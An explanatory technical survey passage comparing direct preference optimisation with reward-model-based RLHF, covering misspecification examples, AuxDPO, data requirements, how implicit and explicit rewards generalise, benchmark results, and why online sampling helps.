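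Shi and colleagues show with a small example that these gaps can be real. A prompt has three responses with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy can raise the probability of one good response relative to the bad one only by lowering that of the other good response by the same factor. Labellers like the two good responses equally, so the DPO loss is lowest at the starting point, and the average reward stays at 0.67. RLHF with a low beta learns to give one of the good responses nearly every time, which brings the average reward close to 1.

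The result reverses if the restriction applies to the reward model instead, so that the bad response's reward must lie halfway between the rewards of the two good ones. The best fit then gives all three responses the same reward, and RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO, whose policy is unrestricted, still learns to avoid the bad response.

When both classes are misspecified, which method does better depends on whether the reward model or the policy's implicit reward is closer to the truth in the ways that affect the final policy. If the classes can express exactly the same reward functions, both methods reach the same imperfect policy, even without Swamy and colleagues' extra assumption about the reference model. Online DPO, which gathers new comparisons between the current policy's responses during training, can beat both methods in this case, but it can't always close the gap when only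 the policy class is misspecified.

It is an open question which of these cases describes a real language model. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, because it has a harder function to learn. For example, suppose labellers care only about whether an answer is correct, so the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and beta is 1. The reference model goes on to a correct answer 90% of the time after one opening word and 10% of the time after another. A reward model can ignore the opening word, but the best policy has to multiply the reference model's odds of choosing the first word over the second by about 2.2. It must therefore learn how the reference model would finish each answer as well as which answers are correct.

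The team checked the predictions with GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when the policy was weak and the reward was perfect, and DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the policy was fully trainable. These runs used online DPO, so they are better evidence about the theory than about ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset.

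### How the mix of comparisons can mislead DPO

In the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, DPO merely fails to improve the policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example in which DPO makes the policy worse, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to

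(e^θ, e^−θ, 1)

With θ = 0, the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and its expected reward is 1.00. Raising θ shifts probability from response 2 to response 1, which is the wrong direction because response 2 is the best.

Suppose beta is 10 and nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The implicit reward gap between those two responses is beta times θ, and the true gap is 1, so DPO sets θ to about 0.1. Response 1's probability rises to 0.37 and response 2's falls to 0.30. The expected reward drops to 0.97, even though the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

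This happens because the policy can express only a narrow range of reward functions. Apart from a constant, its implicit rewards always have the form (α, −α, 0), where α is beta times θ. No value of α matches the true rewards, (1, 2, 0), so DPO finds the closest fit. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this fit is a projection. Of the reward functions the policy can express, DPO selects the one whose predicted choice probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the labellers' true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When one pair dominates, DPO fits that pair well and the others poorly. Here the result is (1, −1, 0), which ranks the best response last.

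RLHF with the true reward weighs the responses differently. It adjusts θ according to its effect on the policy's average reward, regardless of how many comparisons each pair has. Moving probability from response 1 to response 2 gains a point of reward, so the best θ is about −0.05, which gives an expected reward of 1.02. The table shows how much DPO's result depends on the mix of comparisons.

| Training | θ | Expected reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
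|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

When most comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, DPO moves in the right direction but so far that the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward. The numbers are small because a beta of 10 keeps the policy close to the reference model. With a beta of 0.1 and most comparisons between responses 1 and 3, DPO would choose response 1 almost every time, for a reward of 1, while RLHF with the true reward would choose response 2 almost every time, for a reward of 2.

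A separate reward model isn't enough to avoid the failure. If it could express only rewards of the form (α, −α, 0), it would also learn (1, −1, 0) from the same comparisons, and reinforcement learning would then set θ to 0.1, as DPO does. RLHF does better in this example because its reward model can assign any reward to each of the three responses. Some comparisons must also involve response 2, since no reward model can learn that response's reward from comparisons between the other two.

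### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to correct this failure without training a separate reward model. Their starting point is that different reward functions can lead RLHF to the same policy. In the three-response example, changing θ mainly shifts probability between responses 1 and 2, so near the reference model only the difference between their rewards matters. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the best θ unchanged.

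During training, AuxDPO adds a separate adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty keeps these numbers close to the combinations that would leave the RLHF policy unchanged. In the example, a θ of −0.05 gives implicit rewards of (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding 1.5 to the first two gives (1, 2, 0), the true rewards. All three comparisons now fit exactly, so DPO no longer has to fit one pair worse to fit another better, and the proportions of the comparisons in the data don't matter as long as each appears often enough. The added numbers are needed only for training, and the policy keeps its θ of −0.05.

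For a language model, this adds two numbers per preference pair, far fewer than the number of weights in the model. The theory is accurate only when beta is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model, but values around 0.1 are common in practice.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly. It answered 27.1% correctly after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the team trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The experiments had no two-stage RLHF baseline, so they don't show whether AuxDPO improved the model by bringing it closer to the RLHF solution.

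### What changes with limited data

With a finite dataset, two methods that would eventually agree can still differ in how many pairs they need. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, made an early comparison. They considered rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features, and policies whose log-probabilities are, apart from a normalising constant, weighted sums of features too. With n preference pairs, they found that the estimation error grows in proportion to

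- √(d_R / n) for RLHF, where d_R is the number of reward features
- d_P / (βn) for DPO, where d_P is the number of policy features

If beta is about √(d_P / n), the DPO error becomes √(d_P / n), and the method with fewer features to learn has the smaller error. With a million pairs, 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, the errors would be about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants.

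Nika and colleagues also studied the case where no weighted sum of the features can match the true reward. RLHF then has an error that more data can't remove, while adjusting beta can reduce the corresponding error in DPO. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' later result for a misspecified reward class, although Nika and colleagues measured reward without subtracting the KL penalty.

Shi and colleagues found that RLHF can need less data even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features and can express everything they need. In their example, responses are two tokens long, and the reward is sparse because only k of the first token's d features affect it. Reward model training can use this sparsity by searching for a solution with few features. Policy training can't, because the policy's probability for the first token must also reflect what the reference model is likely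 to write next. That brings in features that have no direct effect on the reward, as with the opening words in the earlier example.

The average squared error in the predicted reward gaps is at most of order k log d / n for reward learning and at least of order d / n for DPO, where d is the number of features, k is the number that matter, and n is the number of preference pairs. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

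The theorem proves less about everyday practice than this ratio suggests. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least of order d², or about a million pairs in this example. The low error for reward learning requires finding the best set of at most k features, and there are about 10^23 ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. A faster method, which penalises the total size of the weights, has a guarantee of only √(k log d / n), which is 0.008 with a million pairs and worse than DPO's 0.001. The faster method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO. Standard reward model training uses neither method, though it may favour simple solutions somewhat.

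The result depends on the token-by-token structure. If both models instead assign a weighted sum of features to the whole response, they have the same weights to learn and need the same amount of data. Real language models write one token at a time, and some evidence suggests that real rewards are sparse. Shi and colleagues cite work by Yao, He and Gastpar in which an effective reward model used only 4.2% to 7.5% of the available features.

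They also compared ordinary reward model training with DPO, starting from the same GPT-2 model and using between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments. When data was scarce, the separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, both on labels for which response was safer and on those for which was better overall.

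## Whether a fine-tuned policy judges as well as a separate reward model

Developers could use a DPO policy's implicit reward to judge new responses instead of training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well that reward would work on text unlike the training data. The separate reward model judged better in Shi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment. It has also usually judged better in tests on larger models since 2024, most clearly when responses express familiar ideas in new words. The policy sometimes judges better on new subjects.

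### Same network, same pairs, different readout

A controlled comparison trains two copies of a language model on the same preference pairs with the same logistic loss. The copies differ only in how they compute a response's reward. One uses an explicit reward, u · h(x, y), where h(x, y) is the network's hidden representation at the last token (a list of numbers) and u is a list of learned weights. The other uses an implicit reward, which depends on the probability of each token in the response.

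Researchers usually compare the two by ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. A tie counts as half, so guessing scores 50%.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested each model on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The separate reward model and the policy's implicit reward were about equal on familiar data, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. It was ahead in over 90% of experiments on unfamiliar data, where the implicit reward was about 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate in the worst case.

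The table gives the accuracies after training on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

| Model | Familiar data, implicit | Familiar data, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

Gemma-7B's implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward on data similar to its training data but less accurate on other data, so testing on held-out pairs from the training dataset can lead to choosing the wrong judge. Among the exceptions was Gemma-2B trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Its implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit one on two other chat datasets.

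Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts came from the same source but a different language model wrote the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

### New wording and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, repeating each run three times. Both kinds of reward ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so any difference on new data came from generalisation.

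The team had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, to change the wording but keep the meaning. They used two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems to change the subject.

| Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
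| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward won all 18 comparisons on the original wording and all 18 on the paraphrases. Razin and colleagues argue that even an ordinary test set involves a mild change of wording, because its responses resemble the training responses more in meaning than in vocabulary.

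The implicit reward's 22-point lead on RewardBench mathematics may not mean that it is better at checking mathematics. The chosen responses in that set are reference solutions and the rejected ones are a model's mistakes, so they can differ in style as well as correctness. When the team trained on mathematics pairs from RewardMATH instead of chat, implicit accuracy on the RewardBench set fell from 73.7% to 51.5%, while explicit accuracy rose to 98.8%. If the higher implicit accuracy had reflected skill at checking mathematics, training on mathematics should not have removed it.

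After the RewardMATH training, both rewards scored between 43% and 49% on all the chat tests, so their similar results reflect a shared failure. Code gives better evidence that implicit rewards can do well on a new subject, since they led by 8 points after chat training and by 14 after mathematics training. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of this lead open, but the correct and faulty programs in RewardBench often differ by only one or two tokens, which may suit a reward built from token probabilities.

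### Why a synonym can lose reward

Razin and colleagues showed the problem with wording in a smaller experiment. They trained models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using fixed phrases such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these phrases perfectly. On new phrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly.

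Part of the reason is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Suppose a model can answer a question with one of four words, and beta is 1. In the training pair, "yes" is the preferred answer and "no" is the rejected one. An update multiplies the model's unnormalised weight for "yes" by e (about 2.72), divides the weight for "no" by e, and leaves the other two weights unchanged.

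| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.36 |
| Certainly | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |

The policy now ranks "yes" above "no" by 2 points, but it still scores "certainly" and "nope" equally. The reward for "certainly" has even fallen, although the word means the same as "yes".

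An explicit reward changes differently. If the hidden representations stay fixed, one training step changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

The formula contains no term for the words themselves. If the network represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", raising the reward for one also raises the reward for the other. Pretrained networks often represent similar meanings in similar ways, so the explicit reward can use the similarities between synonyms learned in pretraining.

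For longer responses, the implicit update compares each token of the new response with each token of the training responses. A new response that resembles the chosen one tends to gain reward where their tokens match. The effect can reverse where the tokens differ but would fit the same context, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of its substitutes. A paraphrase of the chosen response can then lose reward while a paraphrase of the rejected one gains it, which would explain an accuracy far below 50%.

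Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token responses and fixed hidden representations, an implicit reward trained by gradient descent ranks pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training with exactly 50% accuracy. Under the same assumptions, an explicit reward can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones. These assumptions are strong simplifications, but the researchers found the same weakness in implicit rewards when they trained every weight on full-length responses.

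The team also ruled out two other differences between the readouts as causes of the gap. The explicit reward normally uses only the representation at the end of a response, and it has no reference model. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained an explicit reward on the average representation across the response and an implicit reward without a reference model, but the gap remained. They also tested a judge whose score is its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct. It performed about as well on new wording as the explicit reward did. Token probabilities can therefore support good judgments, and the gap seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own words.

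### Judging an answer without being able to write it

Another explanation is that a policy judges badly because its task is harder. It can raise the reward it assigns to a correct answer only by becoming more likely to write that answer. If writing correct answers is harder than checking them, a network that has to do both might judge less accurately than one that only checks.

Razin and colleagues proved that a policy can judge without learning to write. Suppose an implicit reward gives every correct answer at least δ more reward than every incorrect one. This is possible even if the policy's total probability of writing a correct answer satisfies

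P(correct under the policy) ≤ P(correct under the reference model) × exp(δ/β)

With a δ of 1 and a beta of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solved a problem once in a trillion attempts, the policy could judge every answer correctly and still solve it only about once in 45 million attempts. The judgment depends on how much each probability has changed, so it can be correct even when the probability of generating a correct answer remains tiny.

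The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will produce it. The team tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. The policies behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes when asked to write one for each training and test graph.

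These policies had only one attempt per graph, so they may have had some small ability to find routes, but they still judged routes far better than they wrote them. The task also fits the wording explanation, because every route uses the same few symbols and the test contains no synonyms. The result concerns only judging, and Razin and colleagues accept that the greater difficulty of writing, which Swamy and colleagues emphasise, may still explain differences between the policies that DPO and RLHF produce.

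### Benchmarks of reward models

Public benchmarks cover many more models but rarely control how developers trained them. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) ranked DPO policies alongside explicit reward models on chat, safety and reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 DPO model scored 76.1, while an explicit model with 8 billion parameters led with 89.0. On older preference datasets, the Tülu model scored 52.8%, close to chance, while the five leading explicit models scored between 71% and 75%. Some explicit models had an advantage because they had trained on parts of those datasets, but the Starling models did well without having done so.

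A more controlled test gave the opposite result. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit reward models and DPO policies from the Tülu 2.5 family, trained on the same four datasets. The benchmark tests whether judges can spot errors in factual answers, mathematics and code, and tell safe responses from unsafe ones. The DPO policies' implicit rewards were more accurate for every training dataset, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. However, their best accuracy was only 62.1%, and the tasks differ in subject from most of the training data. Razin and colleagues also found implicit rewards competitive under that kind of difference.

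*RM-Bench* also shows that explicit rewards can depend on superficial features. In its hardest pairs, the worse response has a more attractive style, with more detail or formatting, and the leading explicit model ranked only 46.6% of these pairs correctly. Implicit rewards lost 6 to 14 points of accuracy when computed from the policy's log-probability alone, without the reference model. Developers who want to use a DPO policy as a judge therefore need to keep the model it started from.

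*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the newest broad benchmark, tests whether judges can adapt to what a user wants. Zhou and Li generated four responses to each question in different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each one, so a response that is right for one prompt can be wrong for another. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for a friendly explanation to teenagers.

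| Judge | Type | Correct pairs | Best of four correctly chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

The Skywork model and the DPO policy have different base models and training data, and Skywork's developers built their model only to judge, so the 14.6-point gap between the two doesn't isolate the effect of the readout. The Tülu 3 reward model is a closer match because it shares a base model with the DPO policy, and its lead over the policy is half as large. RM-Mistral-7B scores lowest, no better than guessing, despite its explicit reward.

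In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that the training target matters as well as the readout. They trained judges on correct and incorrect solutions sampled from a fine-tuned model. When the judges had to pick the best of several solutions from the same model, DPO's implicit reward came within 1 point of Q-RM, an explicit alternative. The team then used ProcessBench, where the F1 score measures how reliably a judge locates errors in solutions with an unfamiliar format.

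| Base model | Explicit (Q-RM) | Implicit, trained with DPO | Implicit, trained on partial solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

The last column still uses the log-probability ratio but trains it differently. DPO constrains only the total for a complete response, so many ways of dividing the reward among the steps fit the training data equally well. Gao and colleagues instead trained the running average of the log-ratio, at every token, to predict whether the solution would end correctly. On average, this matched or beat the explicit judge for all four models. The log-ratio can therefore judge well, but this method needs solutions labeled correct or incorrect and does not apply directly to ordinary preference pairs.

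### What accuracy predicts about the trained policy

A policy can rank responses poorly and still generate good ones. In the four-word example, the policy outputs "yes", the answer labellers wanted, 76% of the time. It fails to rank "certainly" above "nope", but this does little harm because it seldom outputs either. Low ranking accuracy matters more when developers use the policy to score responses it would not have generated.

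Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the reward gap. A judge that puts the better response ahead by 0.01 gets the same credit as one that puts it ahead by 2. Reinforcement learning depends on these gaps because the policy has little signal to learn from when all the responses to a prompt receive nearly the same reward. Explicit rewards have a second advantage here. After adjusting for scale, Razin and colleagues found an average gap of 1.01 for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones on the UltraFeedback test set.

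Reward models' benchmark scores have correlated only loosely with the performance of policies trained against them. *RM-Bench* compared four reward models with their PPO-trained policies across mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55, so benchmark accuracy accounted for about 30% of the variation in policy performance. With so few reward models, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). For *RewardBench*, the correlation was 0.21.

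Gao and colleagues trained policies as well as judges. They rewarded the policies with an automatic check of the final answer plus an implicit reward for individual tokens. For Qwen3-0.6B, the check alone gave an average score of 14.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding DPO's implicit reward lowered this to 14.0%, while adding the version trained on partial solutions raised it to 16.3%. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 33.5% to 34.3% with DPO's reward and to 36.3% with the other version. In both cases, the better judge of individual steps produced the better policy, but DPO's reward had seemed almost as good as the explicit one at choosing among complete solutions.

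Lin and colleagues tested the choice of judge most directly. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. The policy then wrote eight responses to each of a new set of prompts, a judge picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. After two rounds, the win rate had risen another 3.8 points, to 13.9%, with a separate reward model as the judge, and 1.0 point, to 11.1%, with the policy's own implicit reward. Both judges had learned from the same preference pairs. The experiment covered only one small model and one benchmark.

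## What fresh samples scored by a reward model add

A preference dataset stays the same while the policy changes. After enough training, the policy may produce responses unlike any in the dataset, which has no labels for which of them people would prefer. A separate reward model can score these new responses immediately, so training can use the policy's current responses. Lin and colleagues used their judges this way when they gave Gemma-2B two more rounds of training on its own responses.

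A reward model's scores for fresh samples add no human judgments, and they should make no difference under the ideal conditions that the equivalence theorems assume. In experiments they usually help, but researchers disagree about why.

### What changes between DPO and PPO

A comparison of DPO with PPO usually changes three things at once:

- the optimiser, which is the rule that turns judged responses into changes in the policy's weights
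- the source of the responses, which may be a fixed dataset or the current policy
- the source of the labels, which may be people, a learned reward model or an automatic check

| Method | Optimiser | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | DPO loss | Fixed dataset | Collected before training |
| Two-stage RLHF | PPO | Current policy | Learned reward model |
| PPO on programming problems | PPO | Current policy | Test cases |
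| Online DPO | DPO loss | Current policy | Reward model or other judge |

If PPO produces a better policy than DPO, any of the three could be the reason. Only experiments that hold some of them fixed can show what the reward model contributes.

### The comparisons of 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. A reward model that was not used in training gave DPO an average score of 0.61 and PPO 0.72. An iterative version of DPO, in which a reward model labelled the policy's own responses, scored 0.68. Fresh responses labelled by a reward model therefore closed more than half of the gap without PPO.

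On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems before PPO or DPO training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO. The labels came from test cases, so this result is not evidence about learned reward models, but it does suggest that the choice of optimiser can greatly affect performance. PPO needed careful tuning. On the easiest problems in another programming set, a basic version of PPO lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%.

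The difference was much smaller on general tasks. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on the same five datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53% to 58%, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

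In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training using the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios. An 11-billion-parameter model provided preference labels in place of humans. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. For the online policy, a 770-million-parameter preference model learned from the same labels and then picked winners among fresh samples. The online policy reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

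The team then saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Although the responses and labels were the same, the new policy did little better than one from ordinary offline training, except perhaps on data from Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm. It therefore seems to matter that each response comes from roughly the current policy. With a simpler loss that only trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so the importance of order depends on the loss.

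Offline training also did poorly with better responses. The finished online policy wrote much better text than the starting model, but an offline policy trained only on pairs of the online policy's responses barely improved on the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies got larger.

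*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) finds that fresh samples matter most when the reference model seldom writes good responses. One task rewarded the shortest possible responses, and another rewarded responses close to the average length, 203 tokens. On the first task, PPO learned faster when it sampled new responses more often. On the second, the sampling rate made little difference because the reference model already wrote responses of the right length. DPO on fresh samples beat both PPO and offline DPO at writing short responses, so online training can help DPO as well as PPO.

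### Responses missing from the data

A theoretical reason for the advantage is that preference pairs constrain a policy only on the responses they contain. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in terms of coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the responses a policy might write.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and beta is 1. The reference model almost never writes C, so the dataset compares only A and B, and labellers choose A 73% of the time. The table shows two policies that fit these labels equally well.

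| | Reference model | Cautious policy | Runaway policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.4995 | 0.730 | 0.073 |
| Probability of B | 0.4995 | 0.269 | 0.027 |
| Probability of C | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| Average DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.11 | 5.9 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, which is the same in both policies, so the data doesn't prevent the policy from writing C 90% of the time, whether C is excellent or nonsense. Two-stage RLHF would detect the change because it samples from the policy and measures the KL penalty on those samples.

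A reward model hasn't been trained on C either, so its score for C may be very wrong. Suppose it gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, but mistakenly gives C a 3. The best policy for those rewards still generates C only about 1% of the time, because C is so unlikely under the reference model. This protection depends on beta and the size of the error. With a beta of 0.1 and the same rewards, the policy would generate C nearly every time.

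Song and colleagues prove a general version. If a reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. RLHF's guarantee therefore requires good coverage only of policies within that limit, while DPO's requires good coverage of every possible policy. Both guarantees can be weak for real text. With a β of 0.1 and scores between −3 and 3, the KL limit is 60, which allows a very large change.

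HyPO uses fresh samples but no judge model. It trains on the original preference pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses. Compared with DPO alone, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarising task from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Some of the benefit of online training therefore comes from fresh responses even when they are not scored. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had achieved in an earlier paper with a similar set-up.

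### Swamy and colleagues' controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues controlled for more differences than the earlier studies did. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same Reddit task (TL;DR), with about 93,000 preference pairs. They used DPO as the optimiser throughout. They started the reward model and the policy from the same fine-tuned model and trained both on the same pairs.

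For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post in the dataset. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The team trained the policy on these pairs with the same settings as before. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries on 600 test posts.

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points with the same number of training steps, and the lead stayed roughly constant when the team trained on smaller fractions of the data. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the original pairs did. To check that the policy wasn't just exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments, the team measured how well it fitted the human preference data, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Online training improved that score too.

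The team sampled all 25 summaries once, before training began, to save computation. The experiment therefore didn't test resampling as the policy changed, but it shows that much of the benefit can appear with a single round of fresh samples.

### Five explanations and their tests

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the advantage before proposing their own.

After rejecting other explanations, Tang and colleagues concluded that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how they help, since the reward model only extends the old labels to new responses. Like the data-processing inequality, this objection concerns information and doesn't rule out a practical benefit from training on responses the fine-tuned model is likely to produce.

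According to the coverage argument, offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference model. Swamy and colleagues counter that HyPO didn't close the whole gap, that SimPO performs well with no reference model, and that their own online and offline runs used the same penalty. The last point is weaker than it looks, because DPO restrains a policy only on the responses in its training pairs, so the same penalty works better when those responses are the policy's own.

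The team tested whether online training is an easier optimisation problem by adding prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data. This nearly tripled the number of new pairs but hardly changed the win rate. The reasoning behind the test was that extra samples can make a solution easier to find even if they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier.

Varied data can't fully explain why online DPO improves on offline DPO. The TL;DR pairs came from many different models, and a reward model might learn more from that variety than a policy can. The team therefore built a narrower dataset in which every response came from the fine-tuned starting model and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced from this data.

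**Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.** The separate reward model was better than an implicit reward at picking the best of many new summaries. But it also predicted held-out preferences better on ordinary data from the same source, and the two abilities went together. Better generalisation therefore describes the advantage without explaining it.

On the narrow dataset, offline DPO trained on the starting model's own responses did about as well as online DPO from the same starting point. This suggests that much of the original gap between them came from training on other models' responses, and that GPT-4o's direct labels were about as useful as a reward model's scores once the responses came from the model being trained. The reward model's distinct contribution was the further improvement after offline DPO, when it could score the changed policy's new, unlabeled responses.

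### The simple-verifier hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues start their own explanation from the idea that judging is often easier than writing, a difference computer scientists call a generation–verification gap. Here the reward model is the verifier and the policy is the generator.

Suppose thousands of policies fit a set of preference pairs about equally well, some of them through a complicated pattern of token probabilities that happens to match the labels. DPO can end at any of them. Two-stage training first fits a reward model, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the reward model should get close to it with relatively little data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, which is a much smaller set.

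Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would reach the same policy as RLHF if its search were limited to that smaller set, provided the set contains the policies the proof needs. The only known practical way to impose that limit is to fit a reward model first. The hypothesis is compatible with the equivalence theorems because it concerns how much data each method needs to find a good solution, not whether one exists.

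Their first piece of evidence is that a small reward model was enough for picking the best of several summaries. One much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

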